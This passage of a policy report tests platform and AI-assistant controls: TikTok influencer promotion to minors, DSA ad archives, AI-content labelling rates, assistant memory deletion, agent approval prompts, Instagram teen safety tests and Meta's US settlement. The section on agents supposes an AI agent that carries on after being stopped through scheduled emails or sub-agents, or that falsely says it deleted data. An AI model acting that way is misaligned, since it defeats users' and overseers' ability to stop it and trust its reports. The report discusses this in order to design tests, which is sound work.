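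The study used only one account for each age and interest, and each account had a single interest, unlike most teenagers. Identical TikTok accounts can get very different feeds, so the exact percentages would probably change if the study were repeated. The contrast between formal ads and other promotion is more reliable, since the match rate for other promotion was about 90 percent for all three minors.

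### How TikTok can comply while minors get profiled promotion

Under Article 3(r) of the DSA, a message counts as an advertisement only if the platform presents it in return for payment specifically for promoting it. Suppose a cosmetics company wants to reach a 16-year-old who watches make-up videos. If it pays TikTok to show her an ad because of that interest, and TikTok knows her age, TikTok breaks the DSA's ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. If the company pays an influencer instead, TikTok's recommender can show her the influencer's video because of the same interest, and the ban doesn't apply.

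Article 26(2) covers promotion by creators, but it only requires platforms to provide a tool for declaring it. TikTok has such a tool, but few creators seem to use it: only 14 of the 237 promotional videos shown to the minors had a label. TikTok says in its guidance for businesses that it also flags commercial videos itself, based on signs such as promotional codes. Yet the researchers found videos with thousands of views that openly mentioned a brand partnership and on which TikTok had taken no visible action. EU consumer law also bans hidden marketing, but it doesn't specifically require platforms to detect it or to stop recommending it to minors based on their profiles.

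Lawyers also disagree about what counts as profiling. Solarova and colleagues cite *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) as one of the works arguing that using data a person has volunteered is not profiling. On that reading, a platform could show make-up ads to a 15-year-old who had ticked "beauty" when she signed up. Solarova and colleagues reply that EU data protection law defines profiling by what a company does with data, however it obtained them. Their reading gives the ban more force, since a platform could otherwise avoid it by asking teenagers to fill in a form.

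They want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, make platforms responsible for missing labels, and extend the ban on profiling to all promotion aimed at minors. They also want the yearly official audits, which mostly use methods from financial reporting and IT, to include tests like theirs.

Extending the ban would be hard because TikTok would have to recognise promotional videos and take them out of minors' personalised recommendations. A model that made a mistake one time in ten would also remove some unpaid videos. Losing a few of those seems acceptable for teenagers, but small creators who weren't advertising anything would have a legitimate complaint and would need a way to appeal.

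### Are the public advertising archives complete?

A notice can help only the person who sees the ad. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep public ad archives so that others can look for scams or discriminatory targeting. *Full Disclosure*, an early test by Mozilla, examined these archives between December 2023 and January 2024. According to Benzaamia and colleagues, it concluded that no major platform had an archive good enough for systematic auditing.

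The most recent independent test is *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT. Researchers found ads in the feeds of Meta's services, TikTok, Google and Snapchat and looked for them in the companies' archives. They also assessed each archive against 13 criteria based on the law. As of April 2026, none of the four fully complied or made it possible to consistently find ads that had been displayed.

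Meta came closest, although ads that researchers had found could later disappear, and searching for a phrase from an ad didn't reliably bring it up. ÖIAT cites a Reuters investigation as a sign that someone deliberately removed fraudulent ads from the archive to make fraud look rarer. On TikTok, obvious search terms often produced no relevant results. Google let people search only by advertiser or web address, so a researcher studying gambling ads would need to know the gambling companies in advance. On Snapchat, researchers could not find most of the ads from the feed. *Snapchat's EU ad repository may breach DSA transparency rules, researchers say* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported similar complaints from another group, AI Forensics, including frequent outages.

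ÖIAT does not report how many ads it looked for or what share it found, so its test shows that the archives have gaps but not how large most of them are. Researchers could estimate this by asking volunteers to record the ads they see with a browser extension. If the volunteers recorded 1,000 ads on each platform and researchers found 900 of them in a platform's archive, that archive would be about 90 percent complete for users like the volunteers. A search might also miss an ad that is in the archive because the search tool is bad, so the researchers would need to search by advertiser as well.

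A more predictable gap in the archives is promotion by creators. Google's archive has no separate section for it, and TikTok's section includes only videos that creators have labelled. At most 14 of the 237 promotional videos that the minors saw in the TikTok audit could therefore have appeared in that section.

Even a complete list of ads wouldn't show who was responsible for the audience. Open Rights Group found that scam ads on Meta's platforms using fake videos of British politicians reached men more often than women. It couldn't tell whether the scammers had chosen interests more common among men or Meta's delivery system had favoured men by itself, because Meta doesn't publish the interests that advertisers select. Benzaamia and colleagues found that the archives of Meta, Google and X attribute every targeting parameter to the advertiser, even though controlled experiments showed that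 the platforms' own systems had added some of them.

In December 2025 the European Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to show the full content of ads, disclose targeting criteria, add new information within 24 hours and improve the search tool. TikTok had two to twelve months to carry them out, depending on the measure. In April 2026, ÖIAT found that TikTok had not yet implemented any of them.

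## Labels on AI-made content and controls over AI assistants

Some of the gardening videos in Ana's feed may show gardens that don't exist. Platforms promise to label realistic pictures and videos made with AI, and a few let her ask to see less AI-made content. Companies that offer AI assistants promise her some control over what happens to her conversations and what the assistant does with her accounts. Labels are easier to test than most features of the feed, because researchers can make a video with AI, post it and see whether a label appears.

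### How a label reaches the screen

A label usually depends on two companies. The first makes the AI tool, which attaches a signal to each file it produces. The signal may be metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The best-known metadata standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The standard records which camera, editing program or AI system produced the file. A tool can also hide a watermark in the picture itself, as Google does with SynthID, or print a visible logo on it.

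The second company runs the platform where someone posts the file. Its software looks for signals it recognises, or a detector estimates from the content whether AI made the file. Platforms also let uploaders declare that they used AI. If any of these indicates AI use, the platform can add a label.

Labelling can fail at every step. Some tools attach no signal that software can read, and people can remove the signals that other tools attach. The tool and the platform may also rely on different standards. Meta AI marked its images with a metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC (2026) reported that Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A platform can also read a signal without telling its users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator,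 a publication that investigates online deception, that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only internally.

Users may not see the labels that platforms add. YouTube used to put many of its labels in the video description, which viewers have to open. In May 2026 it moved the label for realistic AI content below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026).

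### Posting AI-made files and counting the labels

In October 2025 a reporter made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, checked that it carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only YouTube disclosed anything, with a note in the description that called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials from the file. Google replied that adoption of the standard would take time, while Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X and OpenAI did not respond. One video isn't enough to estimate how often any platform labels AI content, but this one was an easy case because it carried the signal that several of these companies had said they would use.

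The same month, Indicator published a much larger test. Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta often missed files that their own tools had made. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was still a work in progress.

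Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The newest test, from September, is in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. They posted the 17 resulting files from empty accounts (only the eight videos on YouTube) and checked for labels after 24 hours.

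| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram went from worst to best in six months. The two tests used different sets of tools, which could explain part of the change. But Instagram labelled all three of the September images from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. If it still labelled only one image in seven, the chance of it labelling all three would be about 1 in 340. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Indicator found that even the device used for the upload could affect the result.

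The September samples are too small to rank the other platforms. YouTube's sample had only eight videos, so its true rate for files like these could be from about 25 to 91 percent.

The four platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Google's Gemini but only one of seven made with Kling AI, although Kling's files also carried metadata. OpenAI's files carried Content Credentials, SynthID and two other signals. Instagram and X labelled both files, TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube did not label the video. TikTok had no technical excuse, since it says it reads Content Credentials and it labelled other files that carried them.

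YouTube labelled a video from Luma as AI-made, although Luma had attached only a visible logo. YouTube's own detection system, in use since May 2026, may have recognised the video without relying on metadata in the file.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also re-downloaded the posted files. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their watermarks. If someone saved one of these videos and it was reposted elsewhere, a platform that reads only metadata would usually find none. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file.

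All of these tests used only AI-made files, so they couldn't measure how often platforms wrongly label real content, such as a photographer's picture of a garden. A platform that labelled every upload would have scored 100 percent. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reviewed platforms' policies but did not test their behaviour, found an appeal process for false labels at only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo.

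YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its detector has added, unless they made the video with YouTube's own tools or the file carries C2PA metadata marking it as fully AI-generated. This lets creators correct a mistaken label at once, but it also lets someone who wants to pass off a fake remove a correct one. A fair test would involve posting both real and AI-made photographs, then reporting how often the real ones were labeled and how often the AI-made ones were not.

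### Deepfakes that people had already posted

When researchers post a file straight from the tool, its signals are intact, but people who want to deceive others have good reason to remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined what people had already posted. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen were subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and five were terms like "deepfake" and "madewithai".

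Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was artificial, looked like a real recording of something that exists or plausibly could, and might fool a viewer with little experience of such content. Of the 400 posts found through the war-and-politics keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33 percent) carried a platform's AI label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

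Given sampling error alone, the true share for posts like these could be between about 20 and 48 percent. The researchers probably also missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried an AI label even though the researchers had found no clear sign of AI in them. These could have been convincing fakes or real videos with false labels, and nobody outside the platforms could tell which.

The labelling rate was higher for posts found through the AI keywords. Someone who writes "madewithai" under a video is open about using AI and may have added the label herself. In the full collection, creators had added roughly 40 percent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added them. Labels therefore seem to work best on videos that need them least because their captions already disclose the use of AI.

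When many AI-made videos have no label, a missing label is weak evidence that a video is real. Suppose Ana sees 300 realistic videos, 60 of them made with AI, and the platform labels 20 of those 60 and none of the real ones. Of the 280 unlabelled videos, 40 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made has fallen only from 20 to about 14 percent, and Ana may have become less careful. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

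Companies' own figures don't show how many AI-made posts they fail to label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many posts carry the company's "AI info" label, but counts only those on which users saw or clicked it. Without an estimate of unlabeled AI-made posts, a rising total could mean better detection or just more AI content.

Meta tightened its labelling rules on 2 December 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, people who post realistic AI-made images, video or audio on Facebook or Instagram now have to label them. Instagram's earlier rule did not cover images. When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it limits the post's reach until the creator adds a label or successfully disputes the decision. This penalty gives creators a reason to label their posts, which they may need because some studies have found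 that AI labels reduce engagement. But it applies only to posts that Meta detects, so creators can avoid it by removing the signals of AI generation and evading the detector.

In November, X was also testing an automated way to find and tag posts that may be AI-made (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Of the four platforms in the September test, X was the only one that didn't require creators to label realistic AI content.

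### What EU law requires since August 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI tools must mark what the tools produce in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that tools on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this visibly by the time a viewer first encounters it, so hidden metadata isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

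The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented garden could count even if it shows no real person. A gardening influencer who earns money from her channel must disclose that such a video is AI-made, but someone who posts one for fun doesn't have to, because the Act exempts purely personal use even when the result goes on social media.

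The Act doesn't require the platform to label the neighbour's video either. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only spreads other people's content isn't responsible for disclosure. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and help people recognise AI content. On this reading, the company behind the neighbour's AI tool must mark the file, but the platform can remove the mark without breaching Article 50.

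The DSA partly fills this gap by requiring very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and other public interests. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure, but as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, platforms are expected, not directly obliged, to use them. A video of an invented garden is unlikely to pose such risks, so Ana might have no legal claim to a label on it.

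Public tools for checking a file were still scarce when the law took effect. On 12 August Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and had fooled all but one. Detectors also tend to work best on their own company's files. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's generator. Gemini still identified all five, but it did badly on videos from OpenAI's Sora. To check a suspicious picture, Ana would first have to guess which company's tool had made it.

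The August and September tests were before the December deadline for older tools, so repeating them in 2027 would test the law more fairly. The repeat should include files that someone has cropped, recorded from a screen or downloaded from another platform.

### Asking for less AI content

TikTok and Pinterest let users ask for less AI-made content. TikTok's setting is in its "Manage Topics" menu. According to PC Gamer, TikTok wrote that the setting should "tailor" the feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely". Pinterest has separate switches for different categories, such as home décor, but Social Media Today explains that they work only on images Pinterest's system can identify as AI-made. In a notice next to the switches, Pinterest promises only that less AI content will appear, according to The Express Tribune's *AI slop*, which also quotes a user whose feed was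 still full of AI content.

Without a baseline, the user's complaint doesn't show that Pinterest's switches failed. Search Engine Journal wrote in June 2026 that nobody had measured whether TikTok's controls change what new users see.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* provides a rough baseline. The company, which sells video-editing software, classed 59 percent of the videos shown to a new TikTok account as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-made content. That was three times the share it had found for a new YouTube user. Kapwing has a commercial interest in such comparisons, and what counts as slop is partly a matter of taste.

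This kind of setting can remove only the videos that the platform recognises as AI-made. Suppose 59 of every 100 videos are AI-made, TikTok recognises a third of them, and the setting hides every one it recognises. About 20 videos disappear and 39 of the remaining 80 are still AI-made, so the share falls from 59 to 49 percent. TikTok might hide more AI-made videos than it labels, because a platform can use signals in its ranking that it doesn't show to users.

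Researchers who tested the setting on matched accounts would have to identify the AI videos themselves. If they counted TikTok's labels instead, the setting in this example would seem to remove all the AI content, even though two thirds of it remained.

### Chats and memories

AI assistants raise a different problem because their most important settings concern data that users can't see. Assistants such as ChatGPT let people opt out of having their conversations used for training, and let them view and delete facts the assistant has stored about them.

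The promise about training is very hard to check from outside the company. Ana could switch training off, tell the assistant about a rose variety she had just invented, and ask next year's model about it. If the model described her rose correctly, and she had mentioned it nowhere else, she would have strong evidence that the company had broken its promise. If the model couldn't describe it, she would have learned almost nothing, because a model rarely reproduces a detail that appeared once in its training data. An auditor would need to trace conversations through the company's records, from when a user changes the setting to when the company selects its training data.

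A promise not to use chats for advertising is much easier to test. Researchers could take a set of matched accounts and refuse the use of chats for advertising on all of them. They could then discuss poker with the assistant on half of the accounts and compare the ads shown to the two halves. More poker ads on the accounts with poker chats would suggest that the company had used the chats anyway.

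Deleting a memory, like resetting Instagram's recommendations, can leave the underlying data in place. Suppose the assistant has stored the note "interested in poker" and can also search Ana's old conversations. If she deletes the note but keeps the conversations, the assistant may still suggest a poker night for her birthday. The company would have deleted what it said it would, though Ana probably expected it to delete more.

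She can test whether the assistant has forgotten by asking for birthday ideas in several new conversations and comparing the answers with those from a new account. Researchers should repeat this test after deleting the note alone, the conversations alone, and both. Asking the assistant whether it has forgotten would tell her less, because a language model can generate the sentence "I've deleted that" whether or not the data has been deleted.

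People also have to find these settings. A usability test could count how many people manage to stop the company from using their chats for training, and how many of those wrongly believe that it no longer stores the chats.

### When the assistant acts for the user

AI agents change what user control means because they can act for the user. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by late October, the broadcaster CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

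Ana can scroll past an unwanted poker video and correct her feed afterwards, but she can't take back an email that an agent has sent to her employer. Controls over an agent therefore have to work largely in advance, by limiting which accounts it can use and requiring her approval for certain actions.

A company's promise that its agent will ask before every purchase is easy to test, because a single purchase made without asking breaks it. But an agent that asks about everything may give its user little real control. Someone who receives forty requests a day may start approving them unread, a form of the "choice fatigue" that worried the Amsterdam court. To test for this, researchers could insert one clearly bad request, such as a payment to the wrong person, into a long series of harmless ones and count how many people approve it.

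Transparency also has to extend to people who never chose to use the agent. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 state that agents must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. If Ana's agent writes to a garden centre to negotiate a price, the person who reads the message should learn both facts. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they need authorisation. Researchers could test disclosure to outsiders by having agents write to addresses the researchers control and counting how many messages include both facts.

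In September 2026 Microsoft proposed a more basic commitment when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This is far more specific than a promise of "more control", and researchers could test it by stopping an agent at different points in a task. The hardest test would be to stop it one action before it finished. They should also check for scheduled emails and other agents it had started, which might carry on after it stopped. A failure today wouldn't break Microsoft's promise, however, because the company had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from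 2027.

Human control over an AI assistant doesn't always mean control by its user. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). In a company, that person might be an administrator rather than the employee whose mailbox the agent is using. If the agent began sending messages the employee hadn't approved, Microsoft could meet Nadella's standard even if she had to phone the IT department to stop it.

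## Settings meant to protect teenagers

Parents can often control a teenager's social media settings, much as an office administrator may control an AI assistant that someone else uses. These settings are a rare case in which outsiders have checked a company's claims feature by feature. In 2025 a team tested almost all of the Instagram safety tools on Meta's own list.

### What Meta promised

Meta announced Instagram's Teen Accounts in September 2024 and said it would move all teenagers into them automatically. The accounts are private by default, and only people a teenager follows or is connected to can message, tag or mention them. Sensitive Content Control, which limits what Instagram recommends, starts at its strictest level. Instagram also filters offensive words out of comments and message requests, mutes notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, and shows teenagers a reminder to leave the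 app after 60 minutes in a day.

Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Parents who turn on supervision can also see whom their child has messaged in the past week, set a daily time limit and block the app at certain hours. In August 2026, Instagram and Facebook still put users under 18 into these accounts automatically, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

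Meta's promises about content vary in strength. It says teenagers can't see sexually suggestive images "even when posted by someone they know", but it says only that Sensitive Content Control makes sensitive posts "more difficult" to come across.

### How the testers worked

The results are in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Its authors include Arturo Béjar, a former head of safety engineering at Facebook who became a whistleblower, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University. The other authors are groups that campaign for children's safety online. The report includes calls for stricter laws, but Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write them.

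Meta's list contained 53 announcements, some about tools that no longer existed. The team left out two entries because testing them would have meant uploading harmful material, and four because they weren't mainly about safety. For each of the remaining 47, it wrote a scenario that set out who does what, when the feature should activate and what should happen.

The scenarios covered a teenager using Instagram normally, a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and an outsider trying to reach a teenager. The team created accounts for teenagers, parents and strangers, left the teenagers' settings at their defaults, and recorded the screens. It ran the tests in March 2025 and again in June and July.

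The team compares this method to crash-testing a car. The method can show that a protection fails, but not how often teenagers are harmed as a result, and the team makes no claim about that. Many of the tests needed no control account, because one message that Instagram should have blocked was enough to show a failure.

| Area | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
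| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 47 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

### What the ratings count

A feature was graded green only if it worked as described, prevented harm instead of just reducing it, made the whole platform safer and was on by default. A yellow feature worked as described but missed at least one of the other conditions. Red meant that Instagram had removed the feature, or that someone could get around it in less than three minutes or by accident.

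Of the 47 features, 17 (36 percent) do what Meta says they do, counting the nine rated yellow as well as the eight rated green. That is a poor record, but about twice as good as the figure that drew attention, which counted only the green features.

The team also didn't always follow its own rules. The two time features that worked were Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, and an activity dashboard, which got a green rating even though users have to turn it on themselves. More seriously, the team gave one of its five red ratings for time features to Instagram's recommendation reset, which it says it didn't test. It tested "Not interested" instead, so its results don't show whether the reset works.

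The 47 entries also overlap and vary in importance. Two, from 2021 and 2024, announced limits on adults messaging teenagers they weren't connected to, and the same flaw undermined both. A tool for pinning friendly comments counts as much in the total as the control over sensitive content. Fairplay criticises Meta for counting its safety tools instead of measuring what they achieve, but "30 of 47" is also a count of tools. The row for sensitive content is more informative than the total, because all eight features meant to keep harmful posts away from teenagers failed.

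### Disputes about facts and disputes about purpose

Meta said the report misrepresents its teen safety efforts, according to an Associated Press story in TribLive. The San Antonio Observer quotes the company calling the findings "dangerously speculative" and saying that its features reduce harmful content and unwanted contact. Meta didn't address the individual findings in either reply, so each has to be assessed separately.

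In 2019 Instagram announced warnings that would ask people to reconsider hurtful comments. Testers posted the insult that Meta had used as an example in its announcement, and no warning appeared. They also found that "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling, had disappeared from the settings. Instagram had also replaced the option to hide view counts with one to hide share counts, without announcing the change.

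The most serious factual finding was that in March 2025 an adult could comment on a teenager's Instagram Story and so start a private chat with her, even if she didn't follow him. Meta had said four years earlier that it was preventing such chats. It had fixed the problem by the second round of tests, which makes it hard to call the finding speculative, but the conversations that had started this way were still there, with no safety notice.

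The evidence about nudges is weaker. Meta promised a reminder to teenagers who spent more than ten minutes late at night in places such as Reels, but the testers never saw one. Instagram may have dropped the reminder or may show it only to some people. Meta could settle this by publishing how many reminders it sends.

Other disagreements are about what a feature is for. Suppose Instagram recommends an adult stranger to Leo, who is 14. If Leo follows the stranger, the stranger can message him. Meta's rule has worked as written, since it blocks messages only from adults the teenager doesn't follow. But Leo's parents probably thought the rule kept strangers away, and Instagram itself recommended this one. It also recommended many adult strangers to the testers' accounts, including some in other countries.

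Parents' view of their teenager's interests has a similar gap. Meta said parents could see the topics their teenager "has chosen to see content from". The test accounts received violent and sexual videos and posts about self-harm, but the linked parents' accounts showed no sign of this, because parents see only the topics the teenager has picked from a list. Meta kept its promise, but a parent who checked those topics would be falsely reassured.

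Meta has the better argument on some points. A warning about an offensive caption appeared in July, but the testers avoided it by misspelling the insult. The warning is meant to make people think twice, and someone who disguises an insult has already thought about what they are writing. The testers also complain that teenagers can't set a firm time limit for themselves. That would be useful, but Meta had promised only a reminder.

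Misspelling is a much better test of the search protections, because people mistype by accident. Instagram blocked certain exact searches about suicide and eating disorders, but half-typed or misspelt versions led to accounts that promoted them. Some searches blocked in English worked in Spanish. In two examples, Meta's AI assistant identified the topic of a misspelt search while Instagram recommended harmful accounts in the results on the same screen. Meta therefore had a system that could catch these searches but wasn't using it to filter the results.

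The dispute over recommended posts is partly about the facts and partly about whether the tests are realistic. When The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Instagram sent sexual videos to teenage test accounts, Meta dismissed the test as "an artificial experiment". The objection has some force against figures on how much harmful material teenagers see. The Molly Rose Foundation, for instance, found that 97 percent of the Reels recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful, but one account can't represent teenagers in general.

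Meta's objection is much weaker against the finding that the filter lets such posts through. In the summer tests, sensitive posts appeared in the home feed before the testers had searched for anything. Posts about self-harm appeared after the testers made searches that Instagram was supposed to block. A teenager in distress might well make the same searches, so the test was less artificial than Meta implied.

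The testers also pressed "Not interested" on videos of graphic injuries and kept getting similar ones. This is weak evidence about the button itself, because there was no matched account for comparison. But Leo shouldn't have needed the button, since the strictest content setting was supposed to keep such videos out of his feed.

### Other platforms, and what teenagers know

A later study, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, extended this kind of testing to four platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok. The researchers tested whether each advertised feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. According to their summary, published by the Social Science Research Council, 51 of 86 features (59 percent) failed. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction.

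That is close to the 64 percent of Instagram features that got a red rating in 2025, but the two figures measure different things because the later study counts a working feature as a failure if it is buried in the settings. A company could fix a buried feature by moving a menu item, while a broken filter may need months of engineering. It would help to know how many of the 51 were broken and how many were only hard to find.

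In a blog post for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Cameron Moy compares the "levers of control" that teenagers have over their feeds, rather than their safety, on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that he found nine common types of control but no standard set across the platforms, and that he considers the controls quite limited.

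Moy catalogued what the platforms offer but did not survey teenagers, so his work can't show which settings teenagers know about or use. Liu and colleagues' survey about YouTube's buttons covered only adults. Teenagers may know the apps better than adults do, or they may care less about settings. Researchers could check by asking a sample of 13- to 17-year-olds to find each control on their own phones and show whether they had changed it.

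Even teenagers who know what they want to change or report may give up because the process takes so many steps. On Instagram, the 2025 testers had to go through 50 switches across ten screens to limit notifications to messages from friends. Reporting a child under 13 took seven steps and a form on a separate website. Fairplay also cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1 percent of users report harmful experiences and that only 2 percent of those who do get help, which means that at most about two in every 10,000 people who have such an experience report it and get help.

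This is a good argument for settings that are on from the start. Leo benefits from a private account even if he doesn't know it's private. But his protection depends on which default the company chooses and whether it works, and a teenager who has never opened the setting is unlikely to notice when it stops working.

### The settlement with the US states

A settlement reached in August 2026 limits Meta's freedom to change some of these defaults. State attorneys general had accused the company of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August, and the two sides settled eight days later. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).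 Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

On 26 August, a federal judge signed the consent judgment, which turns the agreement into a court order. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a six-month period for making the product changes started the next day, so most of the new features should be in place by late February 2027. Meta says most of the terms must stay in force for ten years.

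The changes replace several reminders and optional settings with firm limits, which are also easier to test.

| | Instagram in the 2025 tests | Under the settlement | A simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder after 60 minutes, unless a parent sets a limit | A default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Spend an hour on each app and try to continue |
| Night | Muted notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | No access from midnight to 6 am | Open the app at 12.30 am |
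| Like counts | Teenagers had to hide them one post at a time | Hidden by default | Look at a post from a new account |

None of these tests requires knowing how the recommender works. They should also cover teenagers who try to get around the limits, as the 2025 tests did. At that time, parents could not see whether their child had a second account. If Meta counts the two hours separately for each account, Leo could open a second account and get four hours. If he gives an adult's date of birth, the limits won't apply unless Meta works out his real age.

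David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to what Meta's restrictions on teenagers require. He writes on Techdirt that every user, adults included, will have to go through age estimation, and that Meta will have to collect and keep more information about teenagers. Only parents can loosen the restrictions, and they get a lot of information about their child's contacts and use of the apps. Greene also fears that filters for "age-inappropriate" posts will remove information about sexuality and reproductive health.

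These objections matter for any claim that the settlement gives users more control, because it gives parents more control and teenagers less. That is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old looking for information she doesn't want to discuss at home.

The settlement also lets a state ask the court to enforce the order when a limit fails, whereas in 2025 the testers could only publish their results and hope that Meta would respond. But someone first has to discover that the limit isn't working, and such faults are easily missed. Outsiders had to find the one that let adults message teenagers, even though it contradicted a promise Meta had made in public.

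Researchers could learn more by comparing states. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are outside the main settlement. Texas has its own agreement, and a New Mexico judge ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million and change its products for young people. Florida is therefore the best baseline, unless Meta voluntarily introduces the same limits there. Researchers could use volunteers' phones to record time spent on every app, then compare teenagers in Florida with similar ones in Georgia before and after the changes.

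Such a study should count time on all apps, because Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The company has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. It has a commercial interest in having its competitors restricted, but it may also be right. Leo could stop using Instagram when he reaches the two-hour limit and then spend a third hour on TikTok.

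## How the law checks the claims: required audits, regulators and courts

Few platform controls are under a court order like the one Meta accepted in the United States. In the EU, the routine check is a yearly audit under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). A very large platform selects and pays an outside firm to examine whether the platform meets its legal duties, including the duty to let users choose between versions of its recommender system.

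Meßmer and Degeling warned in February 2023, before the first audits, that without clear guidelines platforms could use audits to make their existing practices look legitimate, which they called "audit-washing". The European Commission has since adopted rules for auditors, but Solarova and colleagues point out that these set no threshold for proof. The rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and each auditor decides what that means for a recommender system.

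### How the first audits checked the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024 and covering August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed an international assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. It lets auditors inspect documents and code, watch procedures, interview staff, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat a procedure themselves.

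| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose how the recommender works | Compared its output before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Protect minors, including from profiled ads | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
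| Show no ads based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could pick only from permitted criteria | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data used in campaigns | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

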